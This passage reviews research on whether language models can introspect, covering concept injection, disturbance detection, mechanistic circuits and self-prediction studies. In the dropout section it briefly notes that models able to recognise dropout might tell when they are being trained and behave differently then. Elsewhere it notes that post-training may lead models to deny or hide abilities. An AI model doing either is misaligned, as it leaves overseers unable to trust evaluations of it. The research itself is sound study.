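Lindsey gave the model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but prefilled the model's answer with "bread", which had nothing to do with the sentence. When asked whether it meant to say "bread", Opus 4.1 usually said that the word was an accident. Lindsey reran the conversation and injected the "bread" vector while the model processed the sentence, before the prefilled answer. This time the model accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for it, much as people did in the experiment with the swapped photos.

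Injecting an unrelated concept didn't have this effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the prefill. The model's answer therefore depended partly on whether its activations before the word fitted that word. Lindsey compares this to checking an earlier intention. The model could also be doing a simpler check of how likely the word was, as long as that check uses predictions it had already computed.

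Injecting the concept slightly past the middle layer of Opus 4.1 produced the strongest effect, while injecting it at the layer that worked best in the first two experiments didn't produce the effect. Lindsey concludes that models probably use several narrow mechanisms for these tasks rather than one general ability to inspect themselves.

### Holding a word in mind on request

The fourth experiment asked whether models can change their internal states when told to. Lindsey instructed them to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or while not thinking about it. Lindsey then compared the activations h on the copied sentence with the vector v for "aquariums", using the cosine similarity:

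cos(h, v) = h · v / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. On average, the similarity was highest when the model was told to think about the word. It was lower when the model was told not to, but usually still higher than for words that weren't in the prompt. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums had nearly the same effect as telling the model to think about them.

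All the models showed this pattern, including those that did poorly in the other experiments. In the older models, traces of the word remained in the last layer, where they could affect the output, but in Opus 4.1 they had faded by that layer. Lindsey notes that this kind of control may not require introspection, because the model only has to follow an instruction and never reports on its state. Anthropic's later paper *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small set of internal patterns that Claude can both report and change on request.

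Lindsey stresses that models still usually fail in these experiments, and that the experiments don't establish how models succeed when they do. Models never encounter injected concepts in ordinary use, so the results may not carry over to their natural states. The vectors may also represent more in the model than the word they came from. Lindsey used only one or a few prompts in each experiment, and a different wording could change the results considerably.

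### A model that answers "no"

Wording had a very large effect. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, using 24 different prompts. They also made the test stricter by injecting the concept only while the model processed the first exchange, whose wording they had fixed, and removing it before asking about it. A transformer stores some of its results for each token in a *cache* and uses them when it processes later tokens. The model could therefore detect the concept only from what remained in the cache.

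With a prompt similar to Lindsey's, the probability that the model's next word would be "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Anyone who only talked to the model would have concluded that it noticed nothing. Adding a short document that explained how a transformer can draw on its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper raised the probability to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one.

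Measured with the logit lens, the probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100% at around layers 58 to 62 of the model's 64, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. One possible explanation is that training taught the model to deny having unusual abilities, though Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not test this.

The document didn't help every model. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the rates of correct "yes" and correct "no" answers, so chance is 50%.

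| Model | Without the document | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

With the document, Llama's score was below chance, which means that an injection made it *less* likely to say "yes".

Qwen-32B did best, at 84%, when the prompt contained a long stretch of meaningless filler text followed by a vague question about whether some concept seemed particularly salient. But this question is easier, because an injected concept is prominent and the model doesn't have to recognise that anyone put it there. The model did about as well when the prompt included the false statement that the researchers had retrained its weights, so its answers don't show that it can tell what kind of change they made.

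Injections hardly affected questions with clear answers, such as whether water contains hydrogen. They had more effect on questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. In the worst case, answers to these questions shifted by 25.8 percentage points, compared with 39.1 for the question about injection. Under several prompts, they shifted more than answers to the injection question did. Part of the effect on the injection question may therefore be that injections make an unsure model more likely to say "yes".

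Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked the model to choose the injected concept from a numbered list of nine, which they shuffled between attempts. They measured success by *mutual information*, which is how much the model's choice reveals about the true concept:

I = Σ p(c, ĉ) log₂ [p(c, ĉ) / (p(c) p(ĉ))]

Here c is the injected concept, ĉ is the model's choice, p is a probability, and the sum runs over all pairs of c and ĉ. Random choices would score 0 bits, and perfect choices would score log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. The document raised the score from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, and the best prompt reached 1.66 bits. With that prompt, the logit lens at layer 62 gave the right number for "programming" 99.9% of the time and for "death" 89% of the time, but never for "cats" or "bread".

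The model had to answer with a number from a shuffled list, so it couldn't succeed just by outputting the injected word. But Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that the injected pattern may have persisted in the cache without the model representing it as something that had happened to it.

### Disturbances that mean nothing

An injected concept always pushes a model towards related words, so it is hard to tell whether the model noticed the concept or was only influenced by it. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* by using disturbances with no meaning. *Dropout* sets each number in an activation to zero with probability p and divides the others by 1 − p to keep the average the same. *Gaussian noise* adds a small random amount to every number. They applied one of the two to the activations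 of a single sentence in the prompt, at every layer, in eight open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters.

When asked to identify which of two sentences the researchers had disturbed, all the models reached about 80% accuracy or more once the disturbance was strong enough, and most reached 100%. A bias toward picking the disturbed sentence doesn't explain this, because over a range of strengths the models still identified which of two sentences was about animals at least 95% of the time, whichever one was disturbed.

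Most models could also detect a disturbance when given only one sentence. Without a disturbance, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At the top of the range, most answered "yes" at least 66% of the time for dropout and 95.9% for noise. Llama 3.1, Olmo 3.1 and Gemma 4 did worse. These rates are much higher than Lindsey's 20%, but the task is much easier because the model only has to pick an answer, not name a concept.

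Naming the type of disturbance was harder. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B became steadily better at it as both disturbances grew stronger. Qwen3-32B strongly tended to answer "dropout". When the disturbance was at full strength, it was right 99% of the time for dropout but only 14.5% of the time for noise, an average of about 57%. It had no such preference between the synonyms "masking" and "jitter", and with these labels it identified noise correctly 86.7% of the time. Fornasiere and colleagues tried 50 unrelated pairs of labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", and none produced the same pattern.

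A linear probe could probably tell dropout from noise easily. It is more surprising that a model can connect the difference with the right word, since these models were trained with neither, according to their documentation. Some developers use dropout only during training, so models that can recognise it might be able to tell when they are being trained and behave differently then.

The ability to find the disturbed sentence also appears earlier in training than the ability to detect concepts. Olmo 3.1 was already better than chance after pretraining alone, whereas Lindsey's pretrained models couldn't reliably detect injected concepts. Singh and colleagues argue that models may spot tampering because they are generally sensitive to anything abnormal, including unusual input.

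### Newer models

Researchers have since tried injection on Mamba models, which carry information forward in a running state instead of relying only on attention to earlier tokens. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) reports tests on Mamba-3 and Nemotron in which the experimenter had already written that the model detected an injected thought, so the model only had to supply the word. Mamba-3's top choice was correct for 49 of 101 concepts, and Nemotron's for 93 of 99. Scores this high are possible because the test leaves out the difficult part, which is noticing the injection.

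In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated a year of injection experiments on a wide range of open models and tested several explanations that don't involve introspection. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that these explanations can account for much of what looks like introspection in these models. The models most likely to have the ability belong to the leading companies, and outsiders can't run the experiments on them without access to their activations. Shiller therefore thinks researchers at those companies should have to show that their models are different.

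## Do the injection experiments show introspection or only the detection of a disturbance?

When a model correctly reports an injected thought, its answer depends on a change in its activations that can't be inferred from the text. But several processes simpler than introspection could produce the same answer. The injection might make the model more likely to say "yes" to anything, or it might leave such an obvious trace that reporting it takes no special ability. Researchers have tested these possibilities by changing the questions and prompts, and looked inside models for the mechanism that produces the reports.

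### A push towards "yes"

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They injected a concept while the model read one sentence, then asked whether it had detected an injected thought there. To measure its answer, they compared two *logits*, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens:

Δ = logit(YES) − logit(NO)

Without an injection, Δ was −3.96, which means the model was strongly biased towards answering "NO". Adjusting for this bias gave an apparent accuracy of 97.3% for the strongest injections at the earliest layer.

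They then repeated the injections with factual questions whose correct answer is "no". At the setting that gave 97.3%, the injection raised Δ by 3.19 for the question about injected thoughts and by 3.22 for the factual questions. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999. The model's apparent detection was therefore entirely a general bias towards answering "YES".

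Lindsey found no increase in Claude's "yes" answers to such questions. *Introspection or entropy?*, an online post about open models, argues that counting answers can hide a shift towards "yes". If "yes" and "no" are the only options, the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e^−Δ), where Δ is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". Suppose an injection raises Δ by 3. If Δ starts at −8, the probability of "yes" rises from 0.03% to 0.7%, and the model still almost always answers "no". If Δ starts at −1, the probability rises from 27% to 88%. A model that is certain the Earth isn't flat but unsure whether a thought was injected could therefore seem to detect an injection, even if the injection shifted both answers towards "yes" equally.

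*Introspection or entropy?* compares the shifts for both kinds of question in 14 models. The average difference was close to zero (0.013), but it ranged from +4.14 in one small Qwen model to −2.83 in a larger one, so the average doesn't show that injections affect both kinds of question equally in any one model. More consistently, injections pulled Δ towards zero, making the model less sure of whatever it would otherwise have answered. In several models, they even made "yes" less likely for questions such as "Is the Earth round?"

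Results differ for larger models. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) used the logit lens to examine trials in which Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, two of the largest open models, denied detecting an injection. In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection. For ordinary questions whose answer is "no", injections lowered this ratio.

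They also asked Qwen questions similar to the one about injected thoughts. At many injection layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore rely mostly on the layers where the two answers differed clearly. Even at one of those layers, Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections in itself more often than it made either of these claims, so a push towards answering "yes" explains some of its reports, but not all of them.

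### Injected thoughts about apples

Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts into the two models. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials, of which there were 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama. The table counts only coherent replies and gives the rates at each model's best layer:

| Model | Detected an injection | Named the right concept | Wrong guesses that were "apple" |
|---|---|---|---|
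| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 21.3% |

When the models guessed the injected concept wrongly, they tended to name common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the concept was. Qwen, when asked simply to "Name a word", gave "apple" a probability of 97%. If the models had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying it, and then guess.

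The models may name the right concept only because the injection continues while they write, which makes the concept's name more likely to appear. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped injecting at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the concept much less at the middle and later layers. Correct guesses also came later than wrong ones, at 15 to 43 words into the reply, depending on the layer, compared with about 12 words for wrong guesses.

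In another experiment, they made the model appear to have written the concept's name before the question, for example by replacing its initial "Ok" with "Bread". At one layer, this raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6.1% to 23.8%. The detection rate rose less, by at most 11.4 percentage points at any layer. The models still reported no injections in control trials, so an out-of-place word alone wasn't enough to make them answer "yes".

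*Introspection or entropy?* describes a more direct test of whether detection depends on the concept. The experimenter asks, "Did you detect an injected thought about oceans?" but sometimes injects an unrelated concept, such as "masquerades". Injecting the matching concept didn't move any of the 14 models significantly further towards "yes" than injecting an unrelated one. According to the post, the models therefore fail Lindsey's criteria of internality and metacognitive representation. The result is evidence that they don't represent "a thought about oceans" as such. It doesn't count against internality, because the models answered with their first token, before they had written any text from which they could infer the answer.

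Pearson-Vogel and colleagues argue that generic noise can't explain how Qwen2.5-Coder-32B picked injected concepts from a list. Lederman and Mahowald reply that lingering traces of the concept could have favoured the right item.

They still tentatively conclude that these models introspect. They compare the models to people, who, in the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's account of introspection, notice something about their own mental processing and then invent an explanation for it. The comparison doesn't settle what counts as introspection, because human introspection is disputed too. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) notes that some philosophers and psychologists regard it as an illusion.

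Even the basic result is sensitive to the set-up. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials with the same Llama model. Under weak injections the model wrote coherently but didn't mention the concept, and under strong ones it repeated words such as "caps" in long, meaningless strings. This replication used only two concepts and ran the model at reduced numerical precision. It also required the model to name the concept, as Lindsey did, so it doesn't contradict the higher detection rates that Lederman and Mahowald found. The post suggests that something specific to Anthropic's training may explain Claude's success, but a test of two concepts in one other model is weak evidence for that.

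### Mistaking a prompt for an injection

In Lindsey's experiment, "someone has altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, so correct answers can't show which of these a model is detecting. Singh and colleagues separated them with a *gaslight* condition, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept. This pushes the model towards the concept without directly changing its activations.

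Several open models first chose between reporting an injected thought and reporting nothing. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B detected a fair share of injections and rarely reported one in control trials, but both also reported injections in gaslight trials. Without the gaslight trials, Llama's results would suggest that it introspects substantially better than the Claude models Lindsey tested.

That result is hard to interpret, because a model that noticed the strange prompt had no way to say so. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third option, that someone had manipulated the model through the text. With this option, Llama performed near chance and reported injections disproportionately often, while Qwen mostly reported that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B, which had also largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options, failed with three as well.

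Llama's mistakes are what we would expect from a model that is sensitive to anything irregular. Qwen's fit this explanation less well, since such a model should at least distinguish both kinds of manipulation from the control trials. Qwen's preference for "nothing happened" may instead mean that adding an option changed how it answered the question.

A model could also introspect on a change without being able to identify its source. A person can notice that they are anxious without knowing whether coffee or bad news caused it. Singh and colleagues accept this point and say that models could probably learn to tell the two manipulations apart. They conclude only that success in the original test doesn't establish introspection.

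### How easy is the trace to find?

Some tests ask *where* an injection happened, so a general push towards "yes" can't explain correct answers. Hahami and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B ten sentences, injected a concept into one of them, and asked which one. The model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It could also tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection up to 83% of the time. However, both abilities disappeared when the injections were in later layers, and Hahami and colleagues describe them as partial introspection.

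Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, asked how demanding this kind of task is. They used OLMo 3 32B, an open model with released versions from many stages of its training. The model read nine sentences while a program added a vector to its activations at every token of one sentence, and then had to identify that sentence. In the main experiment, the vector was four times as long as a typical activation. Rubin and colleagues also trained a linear probe to identify the sentence from the model's activation just before its answer.

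After 8.4 billion tokens, early in training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. In the finished base model, which had no assistant training, the probe reached 99.1% and the model's answers reached 89.6%.

The probe could partly identify the sentence even in an untrained network with random weights. It was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% when Rubin and colleagues shuffled the probe's training labels. Attention passes information from earlier positions to later ones even without training, so a large change to one sentence can still be detected at the end of the text. In another experiment, the researchers used stronger injections and didn't ask the network anything. A probe could still identify the sentence better than chance after 256 more tokens of text.

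A model can therefore succeed at this task by learning to report information that is already easy to find in its activations. Success doesn't show that it could also report its reasoning or its confidence in an answer, which may be much harder to find there. The same caution applies to the experiments in which Fornasiere and colleagues asked models to find a sentence disturbed by dropout or noise.

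The comparison between probe and model is limited because the probe learned from 288 labelled examples at a time, while the model answered without any. Rubin and colleagues also point out that the model may not use the information the probe finds. Their main result also comes from a favourable setting. The finished model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when they moved the injection from layer 0 to layer 6.

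### A circuit for detecting injections

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced the computation inside Gemma 3 27B to find out how an injection leads to a "yes". They used *transcoders*, which are trained to imitate parts of a model using features that are easier to interpret.

They found that some features in the later layers, which they call *gates*, promote the answer "No" by default. Features in the layers soon after the injection, called *evidence carriers*, suppress the gates. Evidence carriers respond more strongly the further an injection pushes the activation in certain directions. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these suppress a shared set of gates. Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers. This separation is consistent with Lederman and Mahowald's finding that models can detect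 an injection without being able to name it.

Macar and colleagues also tested whether some concepts are easy to detect merely because their vectors point in a direction that means "yes". They divided 500 concepts into those the model detected often and those it detected rarely, and found the direction that separated the averages of the two groups. When they gave the easily detected vectors the values of rarely detected ones along this direction, detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. When they instead kept the original values along this direction and replaced the rest of the vector, detection fell to 44.4%, so both parts mattered.

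Another test used pairs of easily detected concepts, A and B. If detection depended on a single direction, injecting A − B and injecting B − A would have opposite effects, and at most one could lead the model to report an injection. In 23.3% of pairs, both did.

These experiments are good evidence that a mechanism inside Gemma connects the injection to the report, and that it is more complex than a push in one direction. They don't show that the model represents its state as an injected thought, because we would also expect a general detector of irregularities to have a shared set of gates that many kinds of disturbance can suppress.

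### The role of post-training

The circuit was absent in the version of Gemma that had not gone through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That version reported injections about as often in control trials (42.3%) as in trials with an injection.

To find out which part of post-training made the difference, Macar and colleagues studied versions of OLMo 3.1 32B. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example replies, did not enable it to detect injections. The ability appeared after *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which uses pairs of replies to the same prompt and makes the model favour the better one. They then trained the supervised version further in several ways. The table shows the detection rate minus the rate of false alarms, in percentage points:

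| Further training of the supervised version | Difference |
|---|---|
| DPO | +14.4 |
| Imitating only the preferred replies | −13.5 |
| DPO with shuffled preferences | +0.6 |
| DPO with reversed preferences | −21.8 |

The comparison between better and worse replies seems to matter more than the replies themselves. No single subject area was crucial, because the effect remained when Macar and colleagues removed any one of them from the training data.

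Preference training may teach the model a firm default answer of "no", which a disturbance can then weaken. This would fit both the gates in Gemma and the finding in *Introspection or entropy?* that injections make models less sure of their answers. It would not explain why, in Lederman and Mahowald's models, injections raised the chance of "yes" for the question about injected thoughts but not for ordinary questions.

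Post-training may also hide some of the ability, so a low detection rate in a finished assistant may understate what the model can do. Macar and colleagues suspected that models learn to deny having thoughts as part of learning to refuse requests. When they removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusal, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and correct naming from 4.6% to 24.1%, though false alarms also rose from zero to 7.3%. Separately, they trained a single vector to add to the model's activations. It raised detection by 75 percentage points for concepts not used to train the vector, without increasing false alarms.

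### Whether something changed, and where

In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, the prompt contains ten labelled tokens. The experimenters inject a concept at one of them or do nothing, and the model answers with a label or "none". They score only the first token of the answer, which avoids using another model to judge the replies. The paper also points out that transcoders may not accurately reproduce a model's own computation.

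| Model | Right position after an injection | "None" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

All three models beat the 10% accuracy expected from guessing among the positions. But the experimenters kept only the 300 concepts that each model could locate best, so accuracy would probably be lower for a typical concept. The labels also made a big difference. When they were digits in a shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13.3% of trials without an injection.

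The study traces the answers to *attention heads*, units within a layer that pass information between positions. A group of 32 *gate heads* in the middle layers affects whether the model reports a change at all, and one or two *router heads* in a later layer help select the position. To test the gate heads, the experimenters ran the same prompt with and without an injection and copied the heads' outputs from one run to the other. Outputs from the run with the injection made the model more likely to report a position when there was no injection, while outputs from the other run made it more likely to answer "none" after a real one. When the experimenters redirected the router heads' attention to another candidate position, that position usually became the model's most common answer.

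These results bear on each of Lindsey's four criteria. The models are accurate more often than chance. Changing the heads changes the answer, which supports grounding, and the models answer before writing any text they could use as evidence, which supports internality. Metacognitive representation is harder to establish. Restoring the gate heads to their undisturbed outputs suppressed the report even when the router heads still supplied the position. If the injection translated directly into a position label, information about the position should have been enough. The model therefore seems to process whether something changed separately from where it changed.

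This division isn't enough to show introspection in the strong sense. A fire alarm panel can use one circuit to sound the alarm and another to show which room is on fire, without representing any of its own states. However, the study treats detecting an anomaly as compatible with introspection, and holds that a report of an internal change can be introspective if it meets Lindsey's criteria. Singh and colleagues require more, so the disagreement is partly about the definition of introspection rather than the evidence.

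In the study, random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors brought accuracy below chance, which makes it less likely that the models were just responding to the size of the disturbance. The gate heads also responded more strongly to some concepts than to others. In Rubin and colleagues' main experiment, by contrast, half the injections used random directions. Since the finished model was right 89.6% of the time overall, it must have been right in at least 79% of those trials. Models may use different cues depending on where the injection occurs and how strong it is.

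### What would separate the remaining accounts

Given a year of mixed results, Shiller doubts that open models introspect but does not rule it out. Shiller also examined how much models' denials of having mental states come from what they have learned to say about being an AI. Macar and colleagues' experiment with refusal suggests that such denials could hide a real ability to introspect.

Shiller's conclusion depends partly on the assumption that current training methods aren't especially likely to produce introspection. Someone who thinks they are could read the same mixed results more favourably. Even so, the results suggest that some open models have an internal mechanism that detects certain disturbances. There is little evidence that this mechanism identifies what the disturbance contains, or that it responds only to changes in the model's activations.

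Combining the existing experiments could help distinguish introspection from the detection of a disturbance. Researchers could measure Gemma's gates while it reads a gaslight prompt. If the prompt suppressed the same gates as an injection does, that would be evidence of a general sensitivity to irregularity. In the 14 open models, detection apparently doesn't depend on the content of the injection, and asking Claude about one concept while injecting another would show whether the same is true of Claude. Researchers could also remove the information that Rubin and colleagues' probe uses and see whether the model can still find the altered sentence.

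Positive results in all these tests would still not show what the mechanism does in ordinary use. To find out, researchers could look for natural changes in a model's processing that activate the same circuit, such as a conflict between two instructions. They could then suppress the circuit and check whether the model's reports about those changes become less accurate.

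## Does a model know anything about itself that an outside observer could not learn?

In injection experiments, researchers disturb a model and test whether it detects the disturbance. They can also ask an undisturbed model to predict its own behaviour. To show privileged access, the model has to predict its behaviour better than an outsider who has had a good chance to study it. A correct prediction alone is not enough, because anyone could predict that a chatbot will multiply 9 by 4 correctly.

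### Two models predict the same behaviour

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) used a second language model as the outside observer. They gave the first model the beginning of a sentence and asked what the second character of its continuation would be. To check the prediction, they had the model continue the sentence in a separate conversation. Other questions were about whether the model would give an even number, or choose the option that made more money. The questions were always about a property of the response, because a model asked for the response itself could ignore the rest of the question and continue the sentence. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

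Binder and colleagues trained the first model on up to 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and trained the second on equally many examples of the first one's behaviour. They then tested both on new kinds of prompts. If A(i → j) is the accuracy with which model i predicts model j, the first model's self-advantage is

A(1 → 1) − A(2 → 1).

| Behaviour to predict | Model predicts itself | Other model predicts it | Self-advantage (percentage points) |
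|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) | +16.7 |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama) | +12.8 |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so the result can't be explained by one model simply being better at this kind of question. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 training examples, still 13.3 points below Llama's accuracy at predicting itself. For GPT-3.5, an older model, the advantage in self-prediction was only 0.8 points.

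The self-trained models also predicted how often they would give each answer. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. It should then predict "a" as the second character 70% of the time. On such questions, training on its own behaviour cut Llama's average error from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, while a model trained on another's behaviour had an error of 21.3 points. The training examples contained only the most likely answer, so they couldn't have taught Llama these proportions directly.

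The models needed training to predict their own behaviour. Before training, GPT-4o did so correctly 32.6% of the time, little better than always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had not simply memorised facts about themselves earlier.

### Changing the behaviour after training

A model might have learned from its training examples what it used to do, without any access to what it would do now. To check this, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o they had trained to predict itself and trained it further on 1,000 responses by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new examples contained no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour. This training also changed how it responded to other prompts.

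The researchers then asked the model to predict its own responses to prompts where its response had changed. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. GPT-4 gave similar results, and GPT-3.5 gave weaker ones. The predictions had therefore partly followed the change, although the model had seen no examples of the correct predictions. The evidence is indirect, because no other model received the same training and tried to predict this model's new behaviour.

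### Where the advantage disappears

The models failed to predict their own behaviour when the response was long. They did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a movie review they would write, the name of the main character in a story they would write, or the length of their response.

The models also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change their answer. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, well above the 50% baseline, but GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%, a self-advantage of −2 points. Users would have more reason to care about this than about the second character of a word. Training in self-prediction also didn't consistently help models on other tests of self-knowledge or in coordinating with a copy of themselves.

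### Simulating an answer is not the same as representing it

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models succeed by *self-simulation*. A model asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" might compute "Fuji" in its middle layers, as it would if it were continuing the sentence. Later layers could then extract the "u". Another model using the same method would compute its own continuation, perhaps "Everest", and answer "v".

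Binder and colleagues did not test this mechanism, but it would explain much of what they found. A model whose behaviour has changed would simulate the changed behaviour, but a movie review is too long to simulate before the model writes the first word of its answer.

Self-simulation gives a model privileged access, since an outsider can't recover "Fuji" from the prompt. But as Singh and colleagues point out, it requires no second-order representation. The model only has to represent a mountain and the spelling of its name. It would do much the same if asked for the second letter of the name of Japan's highest mountain, and nobody would call that introspection. The model may also represent something about its own processing, such as that its answer is a guess, but it can answer "u" without doing so.

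### An outsider who can run the model

Binder and colleagues' outsider learns from examples. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song and colleagues allow the outsider any method that takes no more computation than the model's own. Anyone with access to Llama could run it on the sentence and read off the second character. At temperature 0, the setting in Binder and colleagues' main test, this would nearly always be right and would take about as much computation as prompting Llama for a prediction. Llama's accuracy of 48.5% is far lower. Binder and colleagues concede that one could simply run the model, but Song and colleagues still cite Binder and colleagues' results as evidence of privileged self-access.

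Self-prediction could pass this stricter test if running the model were expensive. A model might, for instance, foresee the conclusion of a long chain of reasoning without going through it. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested this with ethical dilemmas. (The π in the title stands for a model's policy.) They had GPT 5.2 reason through each dilemma several times and recorded how often it chose each option, which gives a distribution p. They also asked it to predict its eventual choice without reasoning (p′), and to answer the dilemma immediately (p\*). They measured the distance from p with

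KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q),

where q is either p′ or p\*, and the sum runs over the two options. Suppose the model chooses option A 80% of the time after reasoning, predicts A 75% of the time, and picks A 50% of the time when it answers immediately. With natural logarithms, the distance is about 0.007 for the prediction and 0.19 for the immediate answer. These numbers are invented, but GPT 5.2's predictions were likewise much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were.

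Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has access to its long-term behaviour. But asking for a prediction may simply make the model consider the dilemma more carefully, which would bring its answer closer to a reasoned one without any self-knowledge. Their analysis of Qwen3-32B gives this explanation some support. When asked for a prediction, the model spread its attention more widely over the prompt at one late layer. Copying this attention pattern into a run where the model answered immediately reproduced 23.9% of the difference between the two conditions. The researchers suggest that wider attention leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma.

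The dilemmas are part of Introspect-Bench, a set of tests that also asks models to do the following:

- predict one of the first ten words of their response
- work out which of five similar questions led to a response they gave
- guess a secret word from clues that another copy of the same model wrote

Across the tests, models without special training predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). This comparison is weaker than Binder and colleagues', because the other models had no examples of the target's behaviour to learn from. The guessing game also shows little difference between models, since they all scored above 90%.

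### Similar models as outsiders

A model may predict itself best only because no other model resembles it as closely. Three of the four researchers behind the stricter definition had already tried to control for this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025). They tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Some were almost identical, such as versions of OLMo that differed only in their random starting values.

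The test used pairs of sentences such as "The keys are lost" and "The keys is lost". A language model assigns a probability to any string of words, so its own preference for sentence S₁ over S₂ is

D = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).

Song and colleagues also asked each model which sentence was better English, and calculated a preference M from the probabilities of its possible answers. If model A has access to its own probabilities, its M should correlate more strongly with its own D than with the D of a very similar model B. To separate this effect from similarity between the models, they accounted for how strongly the D values of A and B correlated.

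The models judged grammar well, both when asked and as measured by the probabilities they assigned to sentences. But their stated preferences correlated only weakly with their own probabilities, never above 0.25. A model's stated preferences predicted a very similar model's probabilities about as well as its own. After Song and colleagues adjusted for similarity between models, they matched the model's own probabilities slightly less well than expected.

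They found the same when models chose the more likely next word. Some of the texts were grammatical but meaningless, or were random strings of words. These have no right answer, so two models' answers can't match just because both are right.

Song and colleagues suggest that Binder and colleagues found an advantage because they trained their models to predict themselves and didn't control for how similar the models were. The results are easier to reconcile than this explanation suggests, because Binder and colleagues' models also predicted themselves poorly before training. A weakness of the grammar test is that it asks which sentence is better English, not which one the model would be more likely to write, so a model could have access to its probabilities and not use them to answer.

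### Predicting labels computed from activations

Predicting behaviour tests access to activations only indirectly. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, tested it more directly with a method based on neurofeedback, in which people see a measure of their own brain activity and learn to change it. For each of many sentences about moral or immoral acts, they averaged the model's activations over the sentence to get a vector h and calculated

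s = w · h,

where w is a fixed direction. The sentence received the label 1 if s was high and 0 if it was low. After reading a series of sentences with their labels, the model had to label a new one. Nobody told it what the labels meant.

Llama 3.1 8B improved as it saw more examples. It did best when w was the direction that separated moral from immoral sentences, less well when w was one of the directions along which activations varied most (found by principal component analysis), and worse still when activations varied little along w. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor a small part of their own activations.

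In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could predict a less obvious quantity. They gave models a false claim, such as that New York is the capital of France, and asked for the capital. They used Patchscopes to check how often "Paris" and "New York" could be read from the model's activations while it reasoned, and divided this frequency, which they call *belief dominance*, into low, medium and high. After seeing 30 examples, the models predicted the correct level for new questions 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

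### What the input already reveals

An outsider may be able to predict a label even if it was computed from a model's activations. In Ji-An and colleagues' best case, the label largely matches whether the sentence describes something immoral, which any reader can judge. Singh and colleagues therefore trained linear probes on only the *input embeddings*, the fixed vectors that a model looks up for each token before its first layer.

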